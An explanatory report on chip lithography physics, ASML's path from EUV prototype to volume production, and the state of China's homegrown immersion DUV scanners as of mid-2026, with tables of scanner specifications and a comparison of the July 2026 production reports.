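# China's domestic chip lithography and the gap with US datacentre computing power

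## How lithography machines, AI chips and datacentres are connected

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the best machines. Export controls keep China from buying the most capable of them, so China is trying to build its own. The effort matters for AI because AI runs on chips whose circuits only very precise lithography can print.

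Several steps separate a lithography machine from a working AI system. The machine prints patterns on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The chipmaker cuts the wafer into dies, small rectangles that each hold one circuit. A packaging plant mounts the dies beside memory to make an AI accelerator, the finished part that trains or runs AI models. A datacentre operator then wires thousands of accelerators together. A new lithography machine adds computing power only if every later step also works, and news stories about Chinese lithography usually cover only one step.

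### How a scanner prints a chip

*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes the cycle that builds up a chip layer by layer. The chipmaker lays a thin film on the wafer and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of the circuit. The scanner's optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. Developing the wafer washes away part of the resist, and etching cuts the pattern into the film underneath. For some layers, the chipmaker also fires ions into the silicon to change how well it conducts. The chipmaker then removes the remaining resist and repeats the cycle for the next layer.

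A scanner prints one rectangular field of the wafer at a time, moving the wafer between exposures until it is full. The pattern on the mask, according to ASML, is four times larger than the pattern on the chip. A die can be no larger than one field, which on ASML's EUV machines (the type that prints the finest patterns) measures at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. A standard 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to about 80 full-size fields, but fewer fit because rectangular fields leave gaps at the wafer's round edge. A wafer can hold thousands of small chips but only dozens of the largest AI dies, which nearly fill a field.

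Chips with billions of transistors (the tiny switches that do the computing) have to be built in many layers. Making the transistors takes several patterns: one to mark out the silicon, another for the gates that turn the current on and off, and others for the regions that receive ions. The wires that join the transistors would short-circuit if they crossed in a single plane, so chipmakers stack them in a dozen or more levels, with vertical connections in between, and each level needs its own patterns. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a policy report for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm logic chip, which is a chip that calculates rather than stores data.

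With 80 steps, a scanner's overlay and throughput matter a great deal. Overlay is how accurately each layer lands on the layer below, and a wire that misses its contact ruins the die however sharp the wire is. Throughput is the number of wafers the machine exposes per hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, a scanner for the moderately demanding layers of advanced chips, holds overlay to 2.5 nm between layers printed on different machines and exposes 330 wafers an hour. But each wafer returns for every layer that this type of machine prints. If a design needed thirty such exposures, one machine could complete those exposures for only eleven wafers an hour, even without stoppages.

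### What sets the smallest feature

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next in a dense row, which equals the line width when lines and gaps are equally wide. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers nearly everything else, including the resist, the mask design and the way light falls on the mask. Engineers can lower k1 with effort, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

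Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nm or longer. In the older "dry" kind there is only air between the last lens and the wafer, and in air the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. Immersion DUV scanners put a layer of water in that gap. Water bends light more than air does, and this lifts the numerical aperture to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. With a k1 of 0.28, which is demanding but realistic:

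0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Lithography* (2011), an industry-wide forecast, put the limit of a single optical exposure at the same 40 nm. ASML's 1980Fi does slightly better, at 38 nm. Even with k1 at its limit and the largest aperture water could allow, the resolution would only improve to about 34 nm. A Chinese immersion scanner as good as ASML's best would face the same limit.

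Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners get past it by changing the wavelength, to 13.5 nm. The aperture of the standard machines is much smaller, 0.33, and the result is still far finer:

0.28 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 11.5 nm

That estimate is slightly too favourable to EUV. ASML quotes a resolution of 13 nm for a machine with this aperture, which implies a k1 of about 0.32. ASML's newer *TWINSCAN EXE* machines have an aperture of 0.55 and a resolution of 8 nm. ASML's product catalogue *DUV lithography systems* includes a dry 193 nm scanner with a resolution of 65 nm.

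| Type of scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Resolution in one exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | below 1 | 65 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 8 nm |

The shorter wavelength makes EUV machines difficult to engineer. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors, each with more than 100 layers of coating and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. A laser produces the light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin every second. Fedasiuk and Torres put the price of one machine at $150 million to $400 million.

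Chipmakers use EUV for the layers with the smallest features and print the rest more cheaply on older DUV machines. Sources disagree on which type of DUV machine prints most layers of advanced chips. An ASML product director interviewed in Brunton's *The popularity of maturity* (2023) says dry machines do, while Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* says immersion machines do. Both cannot be true of the same chip, but on either account DUV prints most of the layers.

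### Why a 7 nm chip has nothing 7 nm wide

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or node, with a length, such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 2 nm. These names are not measurements, so comparing them with the resolutions above doesn't show whether an immersion scanner could make a 7 nm chip. According to Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense*, a node's number matched both the half-pitch of the metal wiring and the length of the transistor's gate until the mid-1990s. Then chipmakers began to shrink gates faster than everything else, and the 130 nm node had gates of 70 nm. Later, features became larger than the node's number. Intel's 22 nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a 40 nm half-pitch. Paolo Gargini, a former Intel engineer who led the industry's roadmap, told Moore that the number had "absolutely no meaning" by then.

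A typical 7 nm process has metal wires that repeat about every 40 nm, a half-pitch of 20 nm. That is half the smallest half-pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure, rather than the sixth that might be expected from the name "7 nm". Chipmakers can close the gap by using several exposures to build up one layer, a technique called multipatterning.

Lithography machines are also loosely named after nodes. In reports from China, a "28 nm scanner" is one meant for making chips at the 28 nm node, and the figure is not a direct measure of its optics. ASML's NXT:1980Di, an immersion model that China has imported in large numbers, can be used with multipatterning to make 7 nm chips. Node names are still useful for ranking one company's successive processes, and they are unavoidable in this subject.

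### From the die to the datacentre

Some of the dies on a finished wafer do not work. The share that do is the yield, and it multiplies straight through to the number of accelerators:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield / logic dies per accelerator

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each and a yield of 50% produce 30,000 working dies, enough for 15,000 accelerators that use two dies each. At a yield of 20%, the same wafers produce enough for only 6,000 accelerators but take just as many hours on the scanners.

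Making an accelerator also requires high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the logic die and feed it data, and a packaging plant that can join the memory to the die. Fedasiuk and Torres treat logic, memory and packaging as three separate bottlenecks for China, with logic the hardest to replicate. The scarcest of the three limits how many accelerators a country can make, so surplus logic dies go unused if there is too little HBM.

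The last step is to install the accelerators in servers and connect them. Hyperscalers such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta do this at the largest scale. The resulting computing power is the number of accelerators multiplied by the performance of each. Performance depends on numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Many accelerators do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two totals are comparable only at the same precision.

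### Who makes what

ASML sells scanners to chipmakers and makes no chips itself. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* lists only one other company, Nikon of Japan, whose immersion DUV machines are capable of mass production. ArF stands for argon fluoride, the type of laser that produces the machines' 193 nm light. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, puts ASML's share of the immersion market in 2024 at 98.7% and Nikon's at 1.3%.

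Other sources put ASML's share nearer 90%, and the difference seems to come mostly from the dates covered. *Nikon aims to challenge ASML's dominance in ArF immersion* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Nikon sold 11 immersion machines in the year to March 2024 and none in the next nine months. Nikon puts the market at a little under a hundred machines a year, so its share is over a tenth in a period that includes all 11 sales. Calendar 2024 includes only those made from January to March, and a 1.3% share that year would be one or two machines, compared with the 129 that ASML shipped.

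ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, and it shipped 48 of them in 2025 along with 131 immersion machines, according to Tom's Hardware. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that all of the most advanced AI chips depend on EUV.

TSMC of Taiwan is the largest foundry that buys these machines. Foundries manufacture chips that other firms design. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes chips at 2 nm. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI accelerators and relies on foundries such as TSMC to manufacture its chips.

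SMIC is China's leading foundry, and its most advanced node in commercial production is 7 nm. Its main customer is Huawei, which designs the Ascend line of AI accelerators. CXMT makes DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM stacks. Two Chinese companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng, have led the work on scanners. SMEE was founded in 2002 and has been the state's chosen builder of lithography machines for most of its history. Yuliangsheng was founded in about 2022 and belongs to SiCarrier, an equipment maker that came out of Huawei.

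### Three questions to keep apart

In July 2026, Reuters reported that a state-owned company in Shanghai had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng and begun to produce immersion scanners (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*). ASML's shares had fallen 8% two days earlier, when the first account of the project came out. To judge news like this, a reader has to ask separately whether the machine exists, whether it makes chips in volume, and whether those chips together provide computing power comparable with what American companies are installing.

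Success at one of these steps is weak evidence of success at the next. ASML had early EUV machines in 2006, but commercial production with EUV did not begin until 2019. The plan in the July report was for about five Chinese immersion machines in 2026 and about twenty in 2027. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase replied that having a handful of tools is different from having tools fit for high-volume manufacturing, which depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

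A country can produce advanced chips in volume and still be far behind in computing power. SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022, made on imported immersion scanners without EUV. Four years later, Fedasiuk and Torres estimated China's output at 1 to 2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. Their estimate covers manufacturing, not the chips installed in datacentres, and it doesn't account for the fact that chips from older nodes generally do less work with the same amount of silicon and electricity.

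## How to tell a prototype from a production machine

Commercial production with EUV lithography began thirteen years after ASML's first EUV machines. For most of that time, a report that EUV worked would have been true, but it didn't work well enough for commercial production. It could make test chips by 2008, and by 2016 one customer could expose more than a thousand wafers a day.

A new scanner goes through five stages: its light source works, it prints a first pattern, a chipmaker tests it in a fab (a chip factory), the chipmaker qualifies it on a production line, and it enters high-volume manufacturing. News reports often describe a scanner as if it had reached a later stage than it has.

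### The five stages and the evidence for each

An EUV programme has to start with the light source. Detecting some 13.5 nm light shows that the physics works, but a scanner needs a great deal of it. The power that reaches the scanner's optics, and how long the source can hold that power without fouling the mirrors with tin, are better evidence of a production machine. In February 2026, ASML demonstrated a 1,000 W source. Its lead technologist for the source said it ran "under all the same requirements that you could see at a customer" (Parameter, 2026). Even so, van Gerven (2026) describes the result as a proof of concept, and heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives 2030 as the date for mass production. ASML is therefore allowing about four years to put a better source into a type of machine it already builds by the dozen. China's 2025 EUV prototype reportedly generates light but is far from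 making working chips. A working light source is much weaker evidence that an immersion DUV scanner is ready for production, because the argon fluoride lasers in those machines are an old technology.

The evidence for a first pattern is usually a picture of fine lines in resist. Such a picture is easy to overrate because slow tools can also print very fine lines. *How ASML Got EUV* (Potter, 2025) gives the example of electron-beam lithography, which draws finer features than light can. IBM had 30 electron-beam systems by the 1980s, but the method needs "many tens of hours" for one 300 mm wafer, so chipmakers use it for masks and prototypes. A more convincing result would show lines of the stated half-pitch across a full field and a full wafer, aligned to a layer underneath. EUV itself reached the first-pattern stage 33 years before it was used to make commercial chips. *Tracing the Emergence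 of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) recounts how Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese company NTT presented an early image in 1986 to an audience that "seemed unwilling to believe" it, though he was right.

A machine can be delivered months before it is tested in a fab, though people often mistake delivery for a test. ASML shipped its first high-aperture EUV machine to Intel in December 2023, and according to Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*, the machine did not expose a wafer until the third quarter of 2024. Where a machine goes also matters. ASML's 2006 machines went to imec, a Belgian research centre, and to a college in New York State, where no commercial product depended on them. After installing a machine, a chipmaker runs an acceptance test to check that it meets the supplier's specification. A fab test continues for months after that, using wafers that also pass through the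 chipmaker's other steps, and measures wafers per day and hours of downtime. These figures are more convincing when the chipmaker reports them.

Qualification is the chipmaker's decision that a machine may print a particular layer of a particular product. Chipmakers usually decide by sending some wafers through the new machine and some through the old one, then comparing the yields. For example, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both high-aperture and standard EUV machines, and that the yields matched. If a high-aperture machine breaks down, Intel can print those layers on a standard one.

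A phrase like "capable of 7 nm" describes what a designer expects of a machine and doesn't mean that a fab has qualified it for production. Even a real 7 nm chip may prove little, because a fab could use a new scanner for one undemanding layer, print the rest on ASML machines, and correctly say that the new scanner helped make the chip. The claim means much more if the fab says which layers the scanner printed.

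High-volume manufacturing means exposing wafers quickly, with little downtime, for years. A product on sale does not prove that its maker can do this, since a company can sell a small batch at a loss. Running totals of wafers processed can also mislead. In September 2026, ASML (2026) and Intel announced that high-aperture machines had processed more than a million wafers, but the total includes certification tests and research. A single standard EUV machine could process as many in a year if it sustained the best weekly rate ASML had recorded by early 2023.

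Annual output per machine is a better guide. ASML (2023) counted the EUV machines that exposed more than half a million wafers in a calendar year. There were none in 2019, when the first products appeared, one in 2020, 15 in 2021 and 51 in 2022.

The word "production" adds to the confusion because it can mean building scanners or using them to make chips. The July 2026 report that China had started production of immersion scanners was about building them. A company can build scanners in series before any chipmaker has qualified one.

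### What ASML's machines achieve

ASML quotes two performance figures for almost every scanner, throughput and overlay. The overlay figures below are for layers printed on different machines of the same type. For EUV, throughput depends on the dose, the light energy that each square centimetre of resist receives.

| Machine | Type | Wafers per hour | Dose for that rating | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
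| NXT:1980Fi | Immersion DUV | 330 | – | 2.5 nm |
| NXT:2100i | Immersion DUV | 295 | – | 1.3 nm |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 230 | 30 mJ/cm² | 0.9 nm |
| EXE:5200B | High-aperture EUV | 175 | 50 mJ/cm² | 0.7 nm |

The NXT:2100i and EXE:5200B figures come from Tom's Hardware. The overlay figure for the NXE:3800E comes from van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, and the machine's throughput figure includes an upgrade that ASML (2026) offered to all customers in April. A successor, the NXE:3800F, should reach 260 wafers an hour and start shipping in 2027.

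Differences in dose can reverse a comparison of throughput. ASML rated the older NXE:3400C at 170 wafers an hour and its successor, the NXE:3600D, at 160. The older machine looks faster only because ASML rated it at a dose of 20 mJ/cm² and the newer one at 30.

Availability is the share of time a machine is ready to run. ASML told investors in April 2026 that its high-aperture machines had passed 80%, and by October they were approaching 90%, according to AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* (2026). Standard EUV machines were at a similar point a decade earlier. Photonics Media's *EUV Exposure Tool* (2016) reports that five machines at customers' sites had averaged more than 80% over four weeks. It is much easier to reach 80% on five selected machines over four weeks than across a whole fleet over a year, so an availability figure should state the period and the number of machines it covers.

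Scanners perform less well in factories than their ratings suggest. At 160 wafers an hour, an NXE:3600D would expose 3,840 wafers in a day. ASML's records up to early 2023 show a best day of just over 3,000 for any single machine and a best week averaging just over 2,900 a day, about a quarter below the rating. Overlay is also worse on product wafers, because heat and other processing steps distort them. For the same model, ASML gave an overlay of 1.7 nm on product wafers, compared with 1.1 nm between machines. Even if a new scanner matched ASML's ratings in a demonstration, it would still need to be tested in a factory to establish how much of that performance it kept.

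In immersion scanners, drops of water left on the wafer can cause defects. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* describes a redesigned hood (the part that holds the water under the lens) that loses less water and so improves yield. A pattern from one good wafer would reveal little about these defects.

### How source power limits throughput

For EUV, the power of the light source is the fourth figure to ask for. ASML's sources now give about 600 W, according to a Reuters report copied on SemiWiki, a forum for the chip industry. A simple formula shows why power matters:

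exposure time = dose × wafer area / power reaching the wafer

wafers per hour = 3,600 / (exposure time + handling time), with both times in seconds

Handling time here covers everything except exposure, including moving the wafer from one field to the next.

Suppose an EUV machine has a 250 W source, the level that Sacra's *EUV power drives ASML vulnerabilities* gives for volume production in 2018. Suppose also that the dose is 30 mJ/cm², at which ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* quotes throughput, and that 1% of the light reaches the wafer. The 1% is a round figure, but it is plausible because an EUV mirror reflects at most about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors and a reflective mask, about 2% is left, and other losses inside the machine reduce it further.

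Exposing the 707 square centimetres of a 300 mm wafer takes 0.030 × 707 ≈ 21 joules of light. The power reaching it is 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 W, and the exposure takes:

21.2 J / 2.5 W ≈ 8.5 seconds

With no handling time, the scanner could expose more than 400 wafers an hour. An estimate of the handling time comes from the NXE:3400B, a machine of the same period, which ASML rated at 125 wafers an hour with a dose of 20 mJ/cm². That is 28.8 seconds per wafer. If its source gave 250 W, exposure took 5.7 seconds, which leaves about 23 for handling. At the higher dose the total becomes:

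8.5 + 23.1 = 31.6 seconds, or about 114 wafers an hour

The formula slightly understates the light needed, because fields at the edge extend past the wafer. ASML's rating assumes 96 full-size fields, which cover about 17% more than the wafer's area. Using that larger area throughout lowers the result by only about two wafers an hour.

With a 10 W source, the same machine would take three and a half minutes to expose each wafer and would finish about 15 an hour. It would still print good patterns, and a laboratory could use it to make test chips, but it would be too slow for commercial production.

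Extra power helps less once exposure is short. At 600 W, exposure takes only 3.5 of the 15.7 seconds the NXE:3800E spends on each wafer at 230 wafers an hour. Handling must therefore take about 12 seconds, roughly half as long as on the older machine, and even an infinitely bright source would leave output below 300 wafers an hour. ASML expects to reach 330 by about 2030 and credits source power for much of the gain. If that is right, either the wafer stages must also get faster, or exposure takes up more of the cycle than estimated here because less than 1% of the light reaches the wafer. A rival therefore has to match ASML's mechanics as well as its light source.

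### How long ASML took

ASML's history is the only complete record of taking EUV from prototype to volume production, and the best one for immersion DUV. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner, the XT:1250i, in 2004, according to the AI Futures Project. The NXT:1950i, the first model in what became its main immersion line, followed in 2009. The 7 nm-capable NXT:1980Di came in 2015, three years before TSMC's first 7 nm production. Immersion therefore took fourteen years, from 2004 to 2018, to reach 7 nm production, though chipmakers used it for coarser chips in the meantime. ASML also had a head start, because it had been selling dry scanners with the same wavelength of light since 1998.

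EUV took longer and ran much further behind schedule. A consortium of chipmakers led by Intel, called EUV LLC, formed in 1997 and hoped to have a machine ready for fabs in 2004. In 2001, ASML assigned a small team to build a prototype, and it shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008. The college in New York State made the first EUV test chips on one of them in 2008. In 2010, ASML shipped the NXE:3100, its first full prototype, to a Samsung research site. VerWey puts the price at $120 million, at least six times what suppliers quoted in 2001.

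ASML shipped its first EUV "production system" in 2013, but products made with EUV did not go on sale until six years later. According to an interview published by TRUMPF, the German company that makes the lasers for ASML's EUV sources, the turning point came in 2016, when the technology met customers' productivity and performance targets. One customer was then exposing more than 1,200 wafers a day on a single machine. The NXE:3400B, which the AI Futures Project counts as the first EUV machine for high-volume production, began shipping in 2017. Samsung and TSMC put EUV into commercial use at 7 nm in 2019, and TSMC started 5 nm production with it in 2020.

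Pessimists also misread the prototypes. In 2005, when only the hard problems remained, one keynote speaker predicted, "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV."

High-aperture EUV has gone much faster:

| Step | Standard EUV | High-aperture EUV |
|---|---|---|
| First machine shipped | 2006 | 2023 |
| First reported result | Test chips, 2008 | Wafer exposed, 2024 |
| First production model shipped | 2013 | 2025 |
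| First products shipped | 2019 | 2026 |

*ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML needed only five research machines before the first production model. ASML already had a working light source and experienced suppliers, and Intel had a production line that could use the machine for a few layers and older scanners for the rest. Wider use will take longer, with Samsung planning to bring high-aperture EUV into high-volume manufacturing in 2028 and TSMC in 2030. The contrast with the thirteen years of standard EUV suggests that the delay depends mostly on how many parts of the system are new at once. Standard EUV is the closer comparison for a company building its first EUV scanner with new suppliers, although it can also copy choices that ASML had to discover.

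### Why Nikon and Canon dropped out

Nikon and Canon led the world in lithography sales in the mid-1990s, so their failure in EUV is hard to blame on inexperience. Both had first backed other technologies. Canon invested heavily in X-ray lithography and gave it up in 2001. Nikon worked on electron-beam lithography alongside EUV, and dropped the electron-beam method in 2005 because it was too slow to compete.

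American policy also held back the Japanese toolmakers. EUV LLC paid for research at US national laboratories and held the rights to the results, but the US government would not let it license them to Japanese companies. ASML was allowed to join in 1999, after promising to build an American factory and buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from US suppliers. The former head of EUV LLC later said that shutting out the Japanese companies had prevented real competition in EUV. In 2001, ASML moved closer to Intel, the chipmaker spending the most on EUV, by buying Silicon Valley Group's lithography business, which had long supplied Intel.

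Nikon and Canon both had the skill to build a prototype. Nikon said in 2007 that its first two EUV machines would go to Intel and to a Japanese research venture. But the machines fell behind schedule and costs kept rising. Canon had abandoned EUV by 2009, and Nikon did so in 2011. VerWey attributes Nikon's exit to the cost of development. The timing fits, because Nikon left when the remaining work was turning prototypes into reliable machines. The licensing ban and the years spent on other technologies probably raised that cost, though the record does not show by how much.

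ASML nearly ran short of money at the same stage. In 2012 it asked its largest customers to invest in return for shares and further EUV development. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC about $1 billion each. Later that year, ASML offered $2.5 billion for Cymer, the American company developing its light source, then the largest remaining technical problem. Intel had also supported Nikon, but with far less money. In 2003 it bought $90 million of Nikon's bonds, partly to keep Nikon working on EUV.

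Chipmakers also gave ASML experience with real wafers, which it could not buy. When a chip fails, the fault may lie with the scanner, the resist, the mask or a later etching step, and only a fab that runs the whole process can trace it. The TSMC director responsible for EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". ASML attributes the rise in its machines' daily output between 2018 and 2022 to customers' improvements to their processes and operations, as well as to faster and more mature scanners. Intel now provides the same kind of information about setup and downtime from its production with high-aperture EUV. Chipmakers give up output to provide this help, because they could have used the same time and wafers to make chips on a proven scanner.

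## China's own immersion DUV machines

SMEE, the company that China chose in 2002 to build its lithography machines, had almost no help of this kind. Chinese fabs preferred imported scanners, so SMEE's machines processed few production wafers and the company had little chance to find their faults. The immersion scanners that went into production in Shanghai in 2026 come from a newer state-owned company, which has taken in engineers from SMEE and from a younger rival, Yuliangsheng. China's largest foundry has been testing Yuliangsheng's scanner since 2025, so the new company starts with an advantage that SMEE lacked.

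### Why fabs did not buy from SMEE

SMEE's first task was to build a dry 193 nm scanner for the 863 Program, a state plan for advanced technology. According to the AI Futures Project, it fell well short, and in 2008 the government tried again through the 02 Special Project, a programme for chipmaking equipment. SMEE was to design the machine and assemble it from parts made by Chinese institutes and companies. According to EqualOcean's *SMEE and China's Attempt to Replace ASML Tools*, the state obliged every company in the project to supply its newest technology to SMEE alone, and SMEE designed each new machine around whatever those suppliers had achieved. ASML also relies on outside suppliers, but firms such as the German lens maker Zeiss already led the world when ASML turned to them for EUV, whereas many of China's suppliers grew out of university laboratories.

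The only scanners SMEE has sold steadily are those that use i-line light (365 nm). Most of them seem to have gone to packaging plants, where features are much larger than in a fab. SMEE earned about $50 million in the early 2010s from a scanner using 248 nm light (known as KrF, after its krypton fluoride laser) before dropping it for lack of interest.

In 2011, SMEE also built a prototype of the SSA600, a dry 193 nm scanner for the 90 nm node. The AI Futures Project says it has had no commercial sales since, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* calls it SMEE's most advanced shipping product and says it was in mass production by May 2025. SMEE may be building a few for buyers that do not make chips for sale, which would fit both accounts. Even if Tom's Hardware is right, SMEE is selling a type of machine that ASML first shipped in 1998.

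A cheap scanner is a poor bargain for a fab if it lowers yield. A hypothetical fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month and sells them for $3,000 each would lose $4.5 million a month, or $54 million a year, if a new scanner ruined 5% of them. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker "has ever dared to activate such a machine". As long as ASML would sell to them, fabs had no reason to take the risk. SMEE could do little to reduce that risk without data from fabs.

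SMEE did better in chip packaging, where customers were willing to buy its machines. In 2025 it moved that business into a new company, AMIES, which delivered its 500th machine that August (a count that presumably includes SMEE's earlier sales). SMEE kept the harder work on scanners for fabs. *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), an American Affairs essay critical of US export controls, reports that SMEE and the Huawei-linked SiCarrier each own half of AMIES.

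### The unconfirmed SSA800

SMEE's 28 nm immersion scanner, the SSA800, was due in late 2022. In December 2023 Zhangjiang Group, a state-backed investor in SMEE, posted online that SMEE had developed a 28 nm machine, but the post then disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company claims chipmaking tool breakthrough* noted at the time that nobody knew when SMEE could build it in quantity. In September 2024 China's industry ministry listed two domestic DUV machines as important breakthroughs, but it did not name their makers and said neither machine was on the market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap*.

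A government contract in December 2025 revived the rumours because SMEE was to supply a machine with the model number SSC800/10. It turned out to be a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm, priced at about 110 million yuan ($16 million). That overlay is tolerable for lines 110 nm wide, but ASML's NXT:1980Fi has an overlay of 2.5 nm. The contract is some of the better evidence of what SMEE can deliver, since the specification comes with a buyer and a price.

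SMEE publicly showed the SSA800 at the SEMICON China trade fair in March 2026, according to 배 (2026), in *'아이성나'로 이어지는 DUV 생태계 해부*, a Korean survey of China's lithography suppliers. The machine on display may have been only a prototype, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that no fab had ever deployed one. American Affairs reports instead that SMEE's first 28 nm system reached SMIC in the summer of 2025, nearly three years late. Other accounts say the scanner that SMIC began testing at about that time came from Yuliangsheng. American Affairs and these accounts are probably describing the same machine, in which case there is no solid evidence that any fab has an SMEE immersion scanner.

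### Yuliangsheng and the tests at SMIC

Yuliangsheng has registered capital of 1 billion yuan. According to American Affairs, SiCarrier and a company called Chuangkewei (Shanghai) Technology each own half of it. Shenzhen's city government, rather than Huawei, controls SiCarrier through its investment companies, but both SiCarrier and Yuliangsheng reportedly employ former Huawei engineers. Huawei also has a strong reason to want the scanner, since it depends on SMIC for its AI chips and SMIC depends on ASML's lithography machines.

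The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng. The machine was designed for the 28 nm node, though multipatterning might let it make 7 nm or even 5 nm chips. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, most of the parts were Chinese, and Yuliangsheng was trying to replace the imported ones. If the machine qualified, SMIC would add it to production lines from 2027. According to an unconfirmed account, Yuliangsheng had delivered three machines to fabs for testing by late 2025.

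This was a real change from SMEE's experience, but its size is hard to judge because SMIC has not disclosed how many wafers it runs through the machine or which layers the machine prints. SMIC has little need to rush, because it already owns enough ASML scanners to print the critical layers of its 7 nm chips, according to American Affairs. It can therefore keep a domestic machine on test away from its most important products, which protects its output but slows the toolmaker's learning.

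### The 2026 production reports

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun building immersion scanners. Reuters named the company a day later, in a report carried by The Straits Times. Later coverage soon merged the two accounts, although they rest on different evidence. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* and TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) describe The Information's findings more fully.

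| Point | The Information | Reuters, in The Straits Times |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Two people familiar with the programme | One unnamed person, plus corporate and recruitment records |
| Maker | Unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai | Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group |
| Output | About five machines in 2026, roughly 20 in 2027 | Repeats The Information's figures |
| First customers | SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT | Repeats The Information's list |
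| Engineers | From several companies, including Yuliangsheng | From Yuliangsheng and SMEE |
| Parts | Mostly Chinese, some critical ones from Japan; delays at local suppliers | No independent reporting |
| Performance | Behind ASML, with more validation needed | Needs more testing and "remains far from matching" ASML's models |

Hua Hong is China's second-largest foundry and mostly makes chips at older nodes. Reuters confirmed that production had begun, but the output plan still comes only from The Information's two sources. Repeated reports of the plan can look like confirmation. For example, *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) attributes the plan's figures of five and 20 machines to Reuters.

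The firmest facts about Aishengna come from corporate records. The company was established in August 2023 and has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), seven times Yuliangsheng's. Its only shareholders, Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, are both state-owned. Registered capital is the amount shareholders have promised to pay in, so it is a sign of the state's commitment and not a development budget. Aishengna has no website and shares an address with Yuliangsheng.

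Reports differ on why the state needed another company. People in the industry told 박 that a new company lets China gather engineers from firms already under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware points instead to pressure for consolidation. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies called the country's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for a national effort. That appeal came more than two years after Aishengna's founding, so it cannot be why the company was founded, but it may be why the teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng ended up there. Pooling the teams avoids duplicated work but leaves China with fewer independent attempts if Aishengna's design turns out badly.

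Accounts of deliveries conflict. Both July reports said deliveries were planned for later in 2026, and Tom's Hardware still said so in August. But *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five systems. All About Industries cites Chinese media reports of six machines by the end of 2026 and credits the machines to Yuliangsheng. Some of these counts may include the test machines Yuliangsheng reportedly sent out in 2025. As of August 2026, neither Aishengna nor Yuliangsheng had confirmed the production report or published throughput or overlay figures.

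### How far along the machine is

Aishengna's scanner is in fab testing, the third of the five stages from light source to high-volume manufacturing. SMIC has been testing the Yuliangsheng machine it seems to be based on, and the first Aishengna machines are going to fabs for validation on production lines, not for output. The five planned for 2026 are under 4% of the roughly 130 immersion machines ASML ships in a year.

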